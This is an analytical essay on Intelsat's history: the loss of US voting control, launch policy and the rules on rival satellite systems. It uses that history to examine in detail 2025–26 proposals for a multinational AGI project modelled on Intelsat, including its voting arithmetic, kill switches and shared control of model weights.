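Developing countries gained the regional seats on the Board, which the United States had proposed in another form, and an equal vote in the two larger bodies. Washburn thought they were satisfied with their representation in the end, though he had represented the other side in the negotiations.

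### Why the United States gave up its majority

Washburn traced the outcome to John F. Kennedy's decision to share satellite technology with the world. Bert Rein, who spoke for the State Department on the delegation late in the negotiations, later made a related argument about the system as a whole in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, written with Frank. It begins with Kennedy's 1961 offer of leadership and its place in the 1962 Act. These commitments made it hard for Washington to treat Intelsat as a purely American venture. But a government can share a service with the world and still hold most of the votes, and the 1964 treaty had promised a renegotiation without promising a smaller American vote. These commitments can explain why American officials arrived in 1969 expecting to give something up, but not why they gave up as much as they did.

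The expected fall in the American share explains more. Washburn said Comsat's managers knew that American use of the satellites would keep growing, but more slowly than other countries' combined use. Membership kept growing and reached 79 by May 1971. Once the United States had proposed that each member's investment should be in proportion to its use, it could keep its majority only if American traffic exceeded everyone else's combined. Kuwait forecast an American share below a third, before domestic calls were added.

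Comsat's majority was quite secure under the interim rules. In May 1971 the Committee had 1.965 percent left to allot to new members, according to COMSAT News' *COMSAT Cuts Atlantic Rates 25%, FCC Denies TAT-6 Cable Proposal* (1971). Newcomers had therefore taken about 15 of the 17 percent that the 1964 treaty allowed them. Under the treaty's formula, this left Comsat with about 51.8 percent, close to the lowest share it could fall to. But keeping the majority would have meant continuing to provide more than half of the investment in a system that other countries were using more and more. The United States gave up the majority in exchange for a share that matched its own needs.

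The partners' bargaining position helps explain why the United States also gave up its veto. The falling US share does not, since officials expected to hold more than a third of the votes for years. Four earth stations linked North America and Western Europe when commercial service began in 1965, and by May 1969 the system had 24. Foreign governments or their telephone administrations controlled most of the places where a satellite call could begin or end. Those administrations had also paid for stations that were of little use without Intelsat's satellites, so breaking away would have hurt both sides.

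Comsat's partners had less damaging options than leaving Intelsat. A telephone administration could send its calls through undersea cables, which it usually owned jointly with American carriers. In June 1971, a month after the treaty talks ended, Comsat was asking the Federal Communications Commission to make the carriers put more traffic on satellites. AT&T wanted to lay an Atlantic cable with 845 circuits. The Commission refused, but invited the carriers to apply for one with 3,500 circuits that could be ready by 1976. Comsat was competing for calls that its partners helped to route, so a permanent quarrel with them would have been expensive.

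There is less evidence that the partners' influence over radio frequencies mattered. The ITU had 135 member countries, and only about half of them belonged to Intelsat, so the rest could in principle have obstructed its use of frequencies. But the ITU's secretary-general, Mohamed Mili, told the 1969 conference that the union's 1963 rules already covered space communications, and he offered to help coordinate. In his speech, which is in the structure committee's papers, he expressed concern for countries outside Intelsat but did not threaten to withhold frequencies.

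Europe's own satellites probably affected the rules on separate systems more than the votes. France and West Germany were working on Symphonie, a communications satellite, and the European Space Conference planned others, but Europe still depended on American rockets to launch them. In October 1970 U. Alexis Johnson offered European governments launches if they joined the American post-Apollo space programme, subject to their Intelsat obligations. Comsat worried that these launches would help its competitors. In January 1971 Johnson tried to reassure Comsat's president, Joseph Charyk, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*. Johnson told Charyk in a covering memorandum that he had used, with slight revisions, the language Charyk had passed to his office the day before.

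This rivalry probably did not force the United States to give up the veto, because American officials had given up on keeping it by November 1968, almost two years before the launch offer. They already knew about the European plans, so the prospect of rival satellites may have contributed, but those satellites were years from being a practical alternative. If anything, the launches gave the United States something to bargain with in 1970.

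Washington wanted wide membership throughout the preparations. State Department officials wanted the conference to give the greatest possible impression that Intelsat was available worldwide, and not "an exclusive club, dominated by the U.S." They invited non-members to attend as observers, and the acting secretary of state, Elliot Richardson, welcomed them when he opened the conference (Richardson 1969, *Welcoming Remarks*). Poland and Romania spoke as observers. The aim of wide membership helps to explain the equal votes in the Assembly and the seats for groups of small countries, which required the United States to give up little. It may also have weakened the case for the veto. The Soviet Union still did not join, though Washburn noted in 1985 that it was using the system.

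In *Renegotiating the World Order*, Lipscy (2017) argues that institutions facing competition from alternatives adapt more readily when members demand change, and he includes Intelsat among his cases. When members can take their business elsewhere, the dominant country has reason to compromise. This fits Intelsat's dependence on traffic that could also go by cable. The European satellites fit the theory less well, because the concession on voting came well before any of them could carry a call. The theory works for the 1971 settlement if the members were responding to competition they expected as well as to competition they already faced.

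In *INTELSAT*, Levy (1975) finds that technology and politics both shaped the organisation. The regime had to suit the technology and still give governments a say. As new uses for satellites appeared, one agency could no longer accommodate the political interests attached to each, and several organisations with different purposes took its place. This explains well why a single global system came under strain. It is less useful for explaining the loss of the American majority, because the technology alone would have given no reason to replace a manager that was launching satellites successfully.

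Wasserman's doctoral thesis, *Satellite communications* (1979), puts more weight on bargaining between changing alliances of governments and companies, each trying to shape the technology to its own needs. On the American side, the State Department wanted a treaty that many countries would sign, Comsat wanted to keep its work, and neither could settle the terms alone. Once the State Department had decided that the veto was unobtainable, Comsat's best remaining option was to get the longest possible handover in return.

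The United States most plausibly gave up its veto because its share was falling and it wanted to avoid a stalemate. Its own proposal to link shares to use would soon have ended its majority, and its officials thought the partners would not accept a permanent treaty that contained a veto. Article XV of the 1964 agreement would have let it refuse and continue under the old terms, but it would then have been running a commercial service with partners who had openly asked for different ones.

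### What the United States kept

The treaty placed Intelsat's headquarters in Washington. The American delegation had expected a similar outcome before the conference opened. A draft of 21 February 1969, in *Comsat and Intelsat Miscellaneous Materials, 1968-1969*, sets out tax exemptions and travel privileges for a headquarters agreement with the host country. Staying in Washington spared Intelsat a move and kept it close to Comsat, which continued to run the satellites from there.

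The interim rules applied until February 1973, so the United States also kept its majority for almost two years after the delegates had agreed to end it. After that, it remained the largest investor and, with three allies, could still block a Board decision. Comsat, which the 1964 treaty had made technical manager, kept that job until 1979.

American officials expected to have more influence than the new rules guaranteed. In the January 1971 letter, Johnson told Charyk that there was "only the remotest possibility" that two-thirds of the Assembly would approve a separate satellite system that the United States opposed as harmful to Intelsat. The United States would have one of about eighty votes there. Johnson was trying to calm a worried company, so he had reason to sound confident, but he evidently thought other governments would follow the American lead without being forced to.

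The American share fell much as Comsat's managers had expected. By the mid-1980s it was 23 percent, according to the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout*. By then Intelsat's own executive had taken over management from Comsat. Its Director General, Richard Colino, had represented Comsat on the American delegation that negotiated the change.

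## Whether members could build rival systems

Apart from the Soviet Union, only the United States had a rocket that could put a useful communications satellite into synchronous orbit, which gave it leverage over its Intelsat partners that did not depend on votes. Until 1973 this probably did more to keep members from setting up competing satellite systems than the 1964 treaty, which did not forbid them. How Intelsat kept its exclusive position matters for the AGI proposals because they would ban training advanced AI outside the project.

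### The "single global" system

The preamble to the 1964 agreement stated the aim of a "single global" commercial system, but no article barred a member from owning or using other satellites. Schwartz (1986), in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, attributes this to a deadlock in the negotiations. The Europeans wanted any member to be free to set up additional satellites if its national interest required them, and the United States wanted one system for everybody. The negotiators put the American aim in the preamble, left the question open for the renegotiation, and assured one another orally that members would keep to Intelsat's satellites. Forethought writes that the interim agreements disallowed regional systems, which is a fair description of the oral understanding but not of the text.

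The Europeans were asking for an exception that Congress had already made for the United States. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 reserved the right to create additional American systems if the national interest required them.

The technical case for a single system was strong in 1964 but weakened soon afterwards. A medium-altitude system might have needed 20 to 50 satellites and a worldwide network of earth stations, which only a large membership could finance. Early Bird's success in 1965 made it clear that three synchronous satellites could cover the globe. The remaining objection to rival systems was mainly economic. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) explains that Intelsat had to cover its own costs, whereas governments could subsidise a regional system that took traffic from it. Officials had also feared radio interference between systems, but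 by 1970 experience suggested that operators could avoid it.

### The American launch policy

In September 1965, President Johnson approved a policy on foreign communications satellites. The White House issued it to the agencies that dealt with space exports as *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965). The first version ruled out American help that would significantly encourage other countries to develop their own systems, and it required written assurances that recipients of any other help would follow Intelsat's rules.

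A July 1967 revision gave US officials more discretion. They could refuse technology that was critical to a communications satellite capability if they determined that the recipient would use it in a way inconsistent with the single global system. The same limits applied to launches, even of experimental satellites. The policy covered complete satellites and rockets, their components, detailed engineering drawings, production methods and launch services, but not earth stations or ordinary scientific publications. Officials judged each request separately and did not have to accept the applicant's account of what the technology was for.

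The United States exempted its own military satellites from the single system. It encouraged selected allies to use those satellites, at their own expense, instead of building their own military systems.

By late 1968 U.S. officials regarded launches as their main means of control. In a set of memoranda, *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968* (O'Malley and O'Connell 1968), J. D. O'Connell, the president's telecommunications adviser, called launches "the one area where the United States can protect its commitments" to Intelsat. Canada had asked for help with a domestic satellite, and O'Connell expected that if the United States launched it outside Intelsat, France would immediately ask for the same treatment. If Washington replied that it launched only domestic satellites, he expected the French to say that the Canadians and Americans had rigged the rules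 to suit themselves.

France wanted Intelsat to become a coordinating body for three regional systems, one for the Americas, one for Europe and Africa, and one for Asia. American officials assumed that France hoped to dominate the European and African system and would leave the Asian one to the Soviet Union. They worried about helping Intersputnik, a planned Soviet system whose first satellite, over the Indian Ocean, could have served India and Egypt as well as most of the Soviet population.

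Comsat was less concerned about a narrower European proposal, which would have allowed a regional system for a compact group of countries after they consulted Intelsat on technical and economic compatibility, without needing its approval. John Johnson of Comsat recommended voting for it. O'Connell's office advised against it, but the definitive agreement ended up very close to the proposal.

### Symphonie

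France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to merge their national communications satellite projects as Symphonie. They split the costs and contracts equally, and Belgium later took a 4 percent share. The partners planned two satellites over the Atlantic that could reach Europe, most of Africa, the Near East and parts of the Americas. Each could relay two television channels or several hundred telephone calls. The Intelsat IV satellites, which Intelsat was about to launch, could each relay twelve television channels.

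The CIA attributed the project to a mixture of technological ambition, hope of profit and concern for prestige. The two governments also wanted a larger share of Intelsat's own contracts, and there was some sign that they were getting it. The share going to firms outside the United States rose from nothing for Early Bird to 3 percent for Intelsat II, 6 percent for Intelsat III, and between 28 and 37 percent for Intelsat IV, depending on incentive payments. A credible rival may have helped Europe bargain for this larger share, but European firms were also becoming more capable.

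At first the sponsors described Symphonie as purely experimental, which made it easier to ask for American help. Within a few months they were saying unofficially that it was the first stage of a working system. They asked NASA for two launches, and NASA replied in October 1968 that it would provide them for a fee if both sides could agree that the project was experimental. Any later use would have to comply with Intelsat's rules.

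Aubinière, the head of the French space agency, personally thought the American reply was a good one. Boisgelin, who handled satellite affairs at the foreign ministry, also welcomed it but regretted that the American definition of "experimental" seemed to exclude regular government traffic. The American embassy in Paris doubted that France had decided what Symphonie was for. The project's directors, however, concluded that the United States would not launch a working successor, so they chose Europa II, a rocket that European governments were developing together.

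That choice limited the design and raised the cost. To stay within the rocket's limit of about 400 pounds, the designers cut the transmitting antennas from three to two. By 1970 the estimated cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million, and the first launch had slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973. The CIA blamed part of the delay on the rule that French and German firms get equal work, which forced managers to reassign contracts several times.

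Europa II failed in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. France and West Germany then asked both superpowers for a launch. The Soviet space agency could not offer one before 1976. The United States agreed in June 1974, after France and West Germany confirmed that Symphonie was experimental and promised to follow Intelsat's decisions if it ever became operational. An American Delta rocket put the first Symphonie satellite into orbit on 19 December 1974, according to the spacecraft record *Symphonie 1*.

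By then Europe had decided to build another rocket, later named Ariane, which ministers from ten countries approved on 31 July 1973. The American launch terms of 1968, and years of argument over what the United States would launch, gave supporters of a European rocket a concrete grievance. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* describes the terms as "a draconian non-compete clause" and presents them as the impetus for Ariane, but this manufacturer's account of its own origins is too simple. European governments had decided in July 1966 to upgrade their joint rocket for synchronous orbit, a year before the Symphonie agreement, and the final American launch contract came eleven months after the Ariane decision. France also wanted independence in rockets for military and political reasons.

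Control over launches enforced Intelsat's exclusivity during the interim period, and no member had a competing international system in service before 1973. Symphonie is imperfect evidence of how strong this control was, because its technical and contractual troubles would probably have prevented a launch before 1973 even if NASA had offered one without conditions. The policy also could not constrain countries with their own rockets, such as the Soviet Union, which set up Intersputnik in 1971.

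### Article XIV of the 1971 agreement

At the renegotiation the United States tried to put the spoken understanding of 1964 into the treaty. It asked members to promise not to establish, join or use any other satellites for international public services, and it wanted separate satellites for domestic or specialised purposes to require the governing body's approval. France led the governments that would accept only a duty to coordinate. Article XIV of the definitive agreement, as published in the United Nations Treaty Series, required members to consult Intelsat before they set up, acquired or used a separate system, but did not ban such systems. The consultation procedure depended on the system's purpose.

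| Purpose of the separate system | Who made the finding | What they considered |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic public services | Board of Governors | Technical compatibility |
| International public services | Assembly of Parties, advised by the Board | Technical compatibility, significant economic harm, and effects on direct links between members through Intelsat |
| Specialised services, such as weather or navigation | Assembly of Parties | Technical compatibility |
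| National security only | Nobody | The treaty did not apply |

The preamble kept the aim of a single global system, and Article XIV required members to act consistently with the preamble. France objected repeatedly to the word "single". The American delegation suggested keeping the word on the understanding that it did not alter the article on members' rights.

Members sponsoring an international system first sent Intelsat details of its services, coverage area, participants and expected traffic, and had to show that it would do no significant harm. The Director General analysed the proposal and reported to the Board, which advised the Assembly. The Assembly had to make its findings within six months and could hold a special meeting to do so. The six months began once Intelsat had all the information it needed, so an incomplete application could take longer.

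The treaty did not define "significant economic harm". The negotiators chose "significant" as a compromise between "substantial" and "any", according to a 1985 Federal Communications Commission order. From 1977 Intelsat compared its projected costs and charges with and without the traffic in question, but it set no numerical limit.

The FCC devised its own test, based on the return on Intelsat's capital. Suppose investors could earn 6 percent without risk and 10 percent on investments as risky as Intelsat. If Intelsat still expected to earn 10 percent after a rival entered, it had suffered no harm. If it expected 8 percent, the harm was not significant. The harm might count as significant only below 6 percent, when Intelsat would have trouble attracting capital. Under this test, a rival could take a good deal of Intelsat's business before anyone had grounds to object.

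An adverse finding was only a recommendation. Schwartz reports that Intelsat, the United States and the companies that wanted to compete all agreed that it did not bind the member concerned. Intelsat held that members had to consider the finding in good faith and explain themselves if they rejected it. The duty to consult was stronger, and a dispute over it could go to binding arbitration. In theory, the Assembly could expel an offender.

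The American government tried to make up for this weakness by attaching its own conditions to launches. In October 1970, U. Alexis Johnson offered the Europeans launches on the condition that Intelsat had made no negative finding. In February 1971, under pressure from Comsat and the aerospace industry, he required a positive finding instead. Either finding needed two-thirds of the Assembly's votes, or 52 if all 77 members voted. The Europeans could therefore secure a launch with 26 friendly votes under the first condition but needed 52 under the second. Twenty-two countries later sponsored the European system, nearly enough to meet the first condition but far short of the second.

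In September 1971, a month after the treaty opened for signature, the United States government confirmed that it would treat Intelsat's vote as binding when deciding on launches. Ten years later, however, an under secretary of state wrote that, for American satellites, the United States would not be bound by a negative finding from Intelsat if it had met its obligations in good faith.

American officials also objected to the area that the Europeans wanted to serve, which included North Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. In October 1972 President Nixon offered to launch peaceful satellites that were consistent with international agreements, wording that each side interpreted differently. The dispute mattered less once Europe could launch its own satellites on Ariane. The United States then had to rely on Article XIV, which required members to consult Intelsat but not to follow its recommendations.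 Intelsat itself placed an order for Ariane in 1977, which, according to a participant's account in Via Satellite, made it easier to argue for a company to sell launches commercially.

### The separate systems of the 1970s and early 1980s

Forethought estimates that Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade. Intersputnik remained small, and the Soviet Union and other East European countries used Intelsat's satellites before they joined it. Domestic systems came first, in the 1970s, and regional systems followed in the 1980s. Intelsat had cleared six separate international systems by 1984 and had not found significant economic harm in any of them. They included:

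| System | Sponsors | First clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Marisat, for ships at sea | United States | 1974 |
| European Communications Satellite system (ECS) | 22 European countries | 1979 |
| Palapa-B | Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand | 1979 |
| Arabsat | Arab League states | 1980 |
| Use of Intersputnik | Algeria | 1980 |

The Board usually asked whether Intelsat would have carried the traffic without the separate system. It found that Arabsat's traffic would have gone by land lines. The European system covered short distances with good ground networks, so the Board doubted that its traffic needed a satellite. Palapa linked remote places in South-East Asia that would have been uneconomical to connect through Intelsat. Algeria's use of Intersputnik would divert very little traffic from Intelsat.

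This was a lenient way to apply the test. It protected the traffic Intelsat already had or could reasonably expect, but not its position as the only international satellite operator. Members could also ask to expand a regional system once it was running, and the Europeans did so in 1980 and 1982 to add spare capacity and digital business services. By the mid-1990s Eutelsat, which ran the European system, served 44 countries, according to the OECD. Thirteen OECD members had domestic satellites by then.

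### Private competitors and privatisation

The United States, which had argued hardest for a single system, then opened the main routes to competition. In 1983 and 1984 five American companies applied to run international satellites, most of them between the United States and Europe. In 1971 the supporters of regional systems, including France and Japan, had agreed that such systems should not compete with Intelsat, but the new applicants intended to compete with it. They offered customers the chance to buy or lease satellite capacity for long periods and to use small, cheap antennas. Intelsat had to charge all users the same rate for each type of service, whatever the volume, which suited developing countries better than large American firms.

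President Reagan determined on 28 November 1984 that the national interest required international satellite systems separate from Intelsat. In July 1985 the FCC conditionally approved three of the applications to build them. Each company had to find a foreign authority willing to use its system, and the United States and that authority's government then had to consult Intelsat under Article XIV.

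The companies could not connect their satellites to the public telephone or telex networks. In forecasts for 1988, ordinary telephone service made up 90 percent of the voice circuits to the 18 countries involved, so the restriction protected most of Intelsat's business on those routes. It left private corporate networks and television open to competition.

Intelsat seems to have made only one adverse finding on economic harm, against Orion, one of the five applicants. Orion still entered the market, and the OECD listed it with PanAmSat and Columbia among the private systems operating in the mid-1990s.

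Intelsat gained members despite competition, growing from 80 governments when the definitive agreements were approaching ratification to 114 by 1989, according to Rein and Frank. The more serious problem was losing traffic to fibre-optic cables, which took over telephone calls between fixed points in the 1990s. Intelsat's share of some important markets fell below 25 percent. Article XIV offered no protection because it covered only satellites.

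The equal-price rule made this competition harder to manage. When Intelsat cut its prices on busy routes to match its rivals, it also had to cut them for developing countries, which had few alternatives and would otherwise have paid much more. Forethought concludes that privatisation came largely because rich countries no longer supported the organisation. The United States also had less reason to pay for influence through satellites after the Cold War.

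Intelsat still had assets of $3.3 billion in the mid-1990s. In the ORBIT Act of 2000, Congress required it to privatise. According to the FCC, the act also set criteria to keep the new company from harming competition. Under *47 USC 763a*, technical coordination had to follow the ITU's procedures instead of Article XIV(d). Intelsat became a private company on 18 July 2001 (FCC 2002). The defence company Lockheed Martin had already acquired Comsat, and in 2025 the FCC approved Intelsat's sale to a competitor, SES.

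## The proposals to build AGI on the Intelsat model

In March 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar, who wrote the Forethought report on Intelsat, proposed Intelsat's early form as a model for building AGI. Other writers had mostly looked to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, or to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar expected people to use AGI mainly for commerce, so they wanted a precedent that had sold a commercial service and was also strategically important to governments.

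### The case made in 2025

One of the two main claims in MacAskill and Hadshar's report is that Intelsat is a "proof of concept", because it shows that several governments can jointly build an important commercial and strategic technology and get what they wanted from it. As evidence, they cite Intelsat's quick success, its long near-monopoly, and the spread of American influence in the developing countries that joined. The evidence about influence is weak, since American films and music would have reached many of those countries anyway. The other evidence is sound, but a single success shows only that such a project is possible. A fuller test would include joint projects that failed, such as the European rocket Europa II.

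The other claim is that a joint project can leave both the United States and its allies better off than if the United States acts alone. The United States chose to build Intelsat with partners when it could have gone ahead by itself, so American officials must have expected to gain from cooperating, though they needed foreign earth stations in any case. The allies got technical information and a say in decisions.

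MacAskill and Hadshar think the gains could be larger for AGI. The United States would get better access to its allies' researchers and resources, more influence over how others develop and use AI, and more legitimacy. The allies would get access to the most advanced systems and some control over them.

They draw several practical lessons from Intelsat's early years:

- Weighted votes, with larger majorities for important decisions, can leave the United States in control of most business and still give its allies some influence.
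- A small founding group can agree quickly. Intelsat took two years to set up, and MacAskill and Hadshar think a joint AGI project would have little time if AGI arrived within about five years.
- Interim terms let governments postpone the disagreements that would otherwise hold up a treaty.
- Founding a joint project gives governments a chance to influence which version of a technology gets built, through funding, guaranteed purchases and bans.

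A small founding group that leaves out China could make a race or a war more likely. The report suggests starting with a few founders who have full access to the technology, and later offering other countries a more limited membership. Under the 1964 interim agreements, the United States gave up long-term influence in return for control over early decisions such as the choice of satellite. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that the United States may refuse a similar trade if it expects its lead in AI to grow.

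The report does not argue that governments should build AGI together, and it says the Intelsat model does not matter if centralising the work is both undesirable and avoidable. It also does not claim that Intelsat is a clearly better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project. It leaves others to work out membership, voting weights and majorities, benefit sharing, enforcement, and the control of dangerous technology.

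### The design of January 2026

Ten months later MacAskill answered most of those questions himself in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The note ends with a plain-English draft treaty for an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI". He expected many of the details to be wrong and published them so that others could criticise something concrete. A day later he posted the same text on the Effective Altruism Forum as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026).

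He mainly wants such a project to have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a short time, and to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The monopoly would let the project slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces the design and its companion notes, explains that he hopes to achieve both goals by giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and leaving the rest to the United States.

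The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founders, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization. He does not propose China as a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse.

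Ownership and votes both depend on equity:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent | Yes |
| The eight other founders | 15 percent together | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10 percent | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23 percent, sold in stages | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train very large AI models without permission and has not attacked members. Countries in good standing would together get 10 percent, half of it divided equally between them and half by population. If there were 150 of them, each would get about 0.03 percent from the equal half. Kuwait's rejected 1969 plan for Intelsat also included an equal portion, but it would have made members pay for their equal shares, while countries in good standing would apparently get theirs free.

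The founders would invest in proportion to their equity. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. If the holders of the other 90 percent of the equity paid for such a run, the United States would owe about $578 billion and the eight other founders about $167 billion in total. Until outside investors bought in, the United States would have to pay about 78 percent of the bills. By comparison, Intelsat's members committed $200 million in 1964.

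Every country with more than 1 percent of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors. Unlike the 1964 agreement, the design has no provision for small investors to combine their shares and send a joint representative. If the eight allies divided their 15 percent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get well under 1 percent and have no seat, despite being a founder.

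### Who would build AGI, and who could stop it

The project would contract out model training to one or more companies, and MacAskill gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, aiming to get so far ahead that it could stop and start. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the extra control would justify it.

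The choice of company resembles Intelsat's choice of Hughes Aircraft as a contractor more than its choice of Comsat as manager. The draft names no company and provides for no manager between the board and the contractors, so it leaves open who would write the contracts and check the work. It gives the project ownership of the resulting models and other intellectual property, whereas after 1973 Intelsat's contractors normally kept their inventions.

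Members would also have to restrict AI training outside the project. The note's summary describes a ban on training any of the most advanced models outside the project, but the draft treaty is narrower. A member could train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The project could change the threshold as methods improved. The narrower version matches a companion note in the series, which argues that an international project should limit only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting.

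The draft relies mainly on trade to enforce this. Members could buy the most advanced chips. Countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty. Any other country would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the data centres once they had produced AGI, so he adds two physical safeguards to protect the allies.

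The first safeguard is a set of kill switches in the data centres. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to the switches. The wording suggests that any one of them could act alone, which would give New Zealand far more power than its vote does. In a footnote, MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept this. He offers a milder version, suggested by his colleague Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the processors and can destroy only its own. If the fractions matched equity, the eight allies together could destroy 15 of every 67 processors the founders owned, leaving the United States with the other 52.

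The second safeguard applies to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The project would encrypt them and give each founder a part, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. MacAskill suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which is easiest to apply to the short key that unlocks the encrypted file. The method hides the key as one value on a polynomial curve and gives each founder a different point on it. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so the curve would have degree five. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, while five points leave every possible key equally likely.

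Four founders could therefore keep the weights locked by refusing to help. But six of the eight allies could unlock them without the United States, even though the United States could block any decision put to a vote. An American government would probably notice this difference, and the design leaves unclear whether it is deliberate.

### Working the votes

The United States would decide all ordinary business alone, because a simple majority is enough and it would have at least 52 percent of the votes. The 1964 agreement gave Comsat the same power.

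Major decisions, such as setting the rules for how the AI behaves, releasing model weights or deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The draft treaty adds others, including decisions on which company to choose, enforcement, whether to exclude an applicant, whether a country is in good standing, and amendments to the treaty.

If all the equity voted, the United States would have 52 of 100 points and need 14.7 more. The eight allies have 15 between them, so the nine founders together would pass the threshold by only a third of a point. If an ally with more than a third of a point refused, the United States would need votes from outside the founding group.

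These terms are close to those of 1964. To pass a major decision, the United States would need about 31 percent of the votes held by others, compared with 32 percent under the original Intelsat quotas.

But not all of the equity would vote. Companies could buy some of the 23 percent and would get no votes for it. The 10 percent for countries in good standing may not vote either, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and promises non-members only a fraction of the profits. Some shares would also remain unsold for years. If the project counted only the votes that countries actually held, the result would change a great deal:

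| Countries that can vote | Total votes | American share | Further votes the United States needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6 percent | None |
| Founders and countries in good standing; companies buy the 23 percent | 77 | 67.5 percent | None |
| Founders and countries that buy the whole 23 percent | 90 | 57.8 percent | 8 |
| Holders of all the equity | 100 | 52 percent | 14.7 |

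If the other countries hold *x* votes, the United States needs (2*x* − 52)/3 of them to reach two-thirds, so it needs none until *x* passes 26. The allies start with 15 votes, so the United States could make every major decision alone until countries outside the founding group held more than 11. If the reserved shares did not vote, other governments would have to buy almost half of the equity on sale to pass that threshold. Until then, the draft treaty would also let the United States amend the treaty alone.

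The 1964 formula avoided this problem by requiring the largest member's votes plus 12.5, so Comsat needed votes from other members however few there were. A fixed two-thirds requirement constrains the United States only if other countries hold enough votes. Counting unsold and non-voting shares in the total would also solve the problem, but the draft does not specify how to count them.

A further rule in MacAskill's main text would protect the allies much better. A major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of nine, with Germany's consent counting the same as New Zealand's. The United States would have to persuade five allies. Any four could block a decision, even though they would hold only 7.5 percent of the equity if the eight allies had equal shares.

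The draft treaty's voting clause omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes, although MacAskill presents the draft as a fuller version of the same proposal. The omission looks like an oversight, but it matters more than any other detail of the voting system, because with few outside shareholders the allies would have no other check on American votes.

Under either version, the other members could never outvote the United States, because together they would never hold more than 48 percent. In this respect the design resembles Intelsat's 1964 interim agreements, which lacked the headcount rule that later let Intelsat's Board overrule the United States.

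### The interim clause

The draft treaty is intended as an interim arrangement. Members are to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If the project built AGI in 2043, they would have only two years, and if it had not built AGI by 2045, they would still have to renegotiate.

Article IX of the 1964 agreement, in the UK Foreign Office text, also combined an event with a final date, but it is easy to tell when satellites are carrying calls. It is harder to tell when AI can do "essentially all economically useful tasks" more cheaply than people can, which is MacAskill's definition of AGI here. The draft leaves that decision to an expert committee if necessary. It does not specify who would appoint the experts, and their appointment is not on the list of major decisions. The United States could therefore choose by itself the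 people who would decide when its interim majority was due for renegotiation.

The draft has no equivalent of the report and conference that Article IX required. It makes nobody responsible for preparing proposals or convening the members. An American government that preferred the interim terms could wait, and its partners could not name a specific duty it had failed to perform.

It also sets no conditions for the new terms, whereas Article IX's conditions at least protected what small partners had invested. An ally with an equal eighth of the allies' share, or 1.875 percent of a trillion-dollar project, would have invested nearly $19 billion with no promise about what would happen to its stake.

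The draft also doesn't specify what happens if the members fail to agree in time. The interim terms could continue, as Article XV provided in 1964, and the United States would keep its majority for as long as it refused a settlement. Or the treaty could lapse, which would end the ban on outside training and leave the members to settle who owned the most powerful AI in the world without an agreed procedure. The prospect of a lapse would put more pressure on the United States to compromise than Article XV did, but a lapse could be dangerous for everyone, and US allies might fear it more than the United States did.

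The members could also treat the definitive arrangements as an amendment to the treaty, which would require two-thirds of the votes. The United States could always refuse, and it could impose its own version if few outside countries held voting shares.

MacAskill's deadline is firmer than Article IX's 1970 target, which Intelsat's members missed by three years without legal consequence. But his deadline could easily be missed in the same way if no rule sets out what happens after the date passes.

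### Why a temporary government?

MacAskill has a stronger reason for interim terms than getting a treaty signed quickly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it.

In a joint project, the governing board would most naturally decide what instructions and values the AGI follows. The board would therefore control the AGI, provided the project's engineers could make the AGI follow those instructions. AGI might then do the research that produces much more capable systems, a process called an intelligence explosion. If this happened quickly enough, and mostly inside the project, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm its rivals without bloodshed. Other governments would have power afterwards only if the project chose to give it back.

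If the argument is right, people who thought they were setting up a research consortium would be writing a constitution for the world. They would probably write a bad one, since nobody has designed such a government before and the world would be changing rapidly. The paper therefore recommends a temporary government, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a certain number of years, and cites Intelsat as an example. By then people would have thought more about the problem and would have AGI to help them.

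Much depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is and how far the project could manage without outside suppliers. The authors say that nobody knows either, and that they cannot rule out the extreme case. They conclude only that the possibility of a world government makes interim terms more desirable than they would otherwise be, and say that other considerations could still outweigh this.

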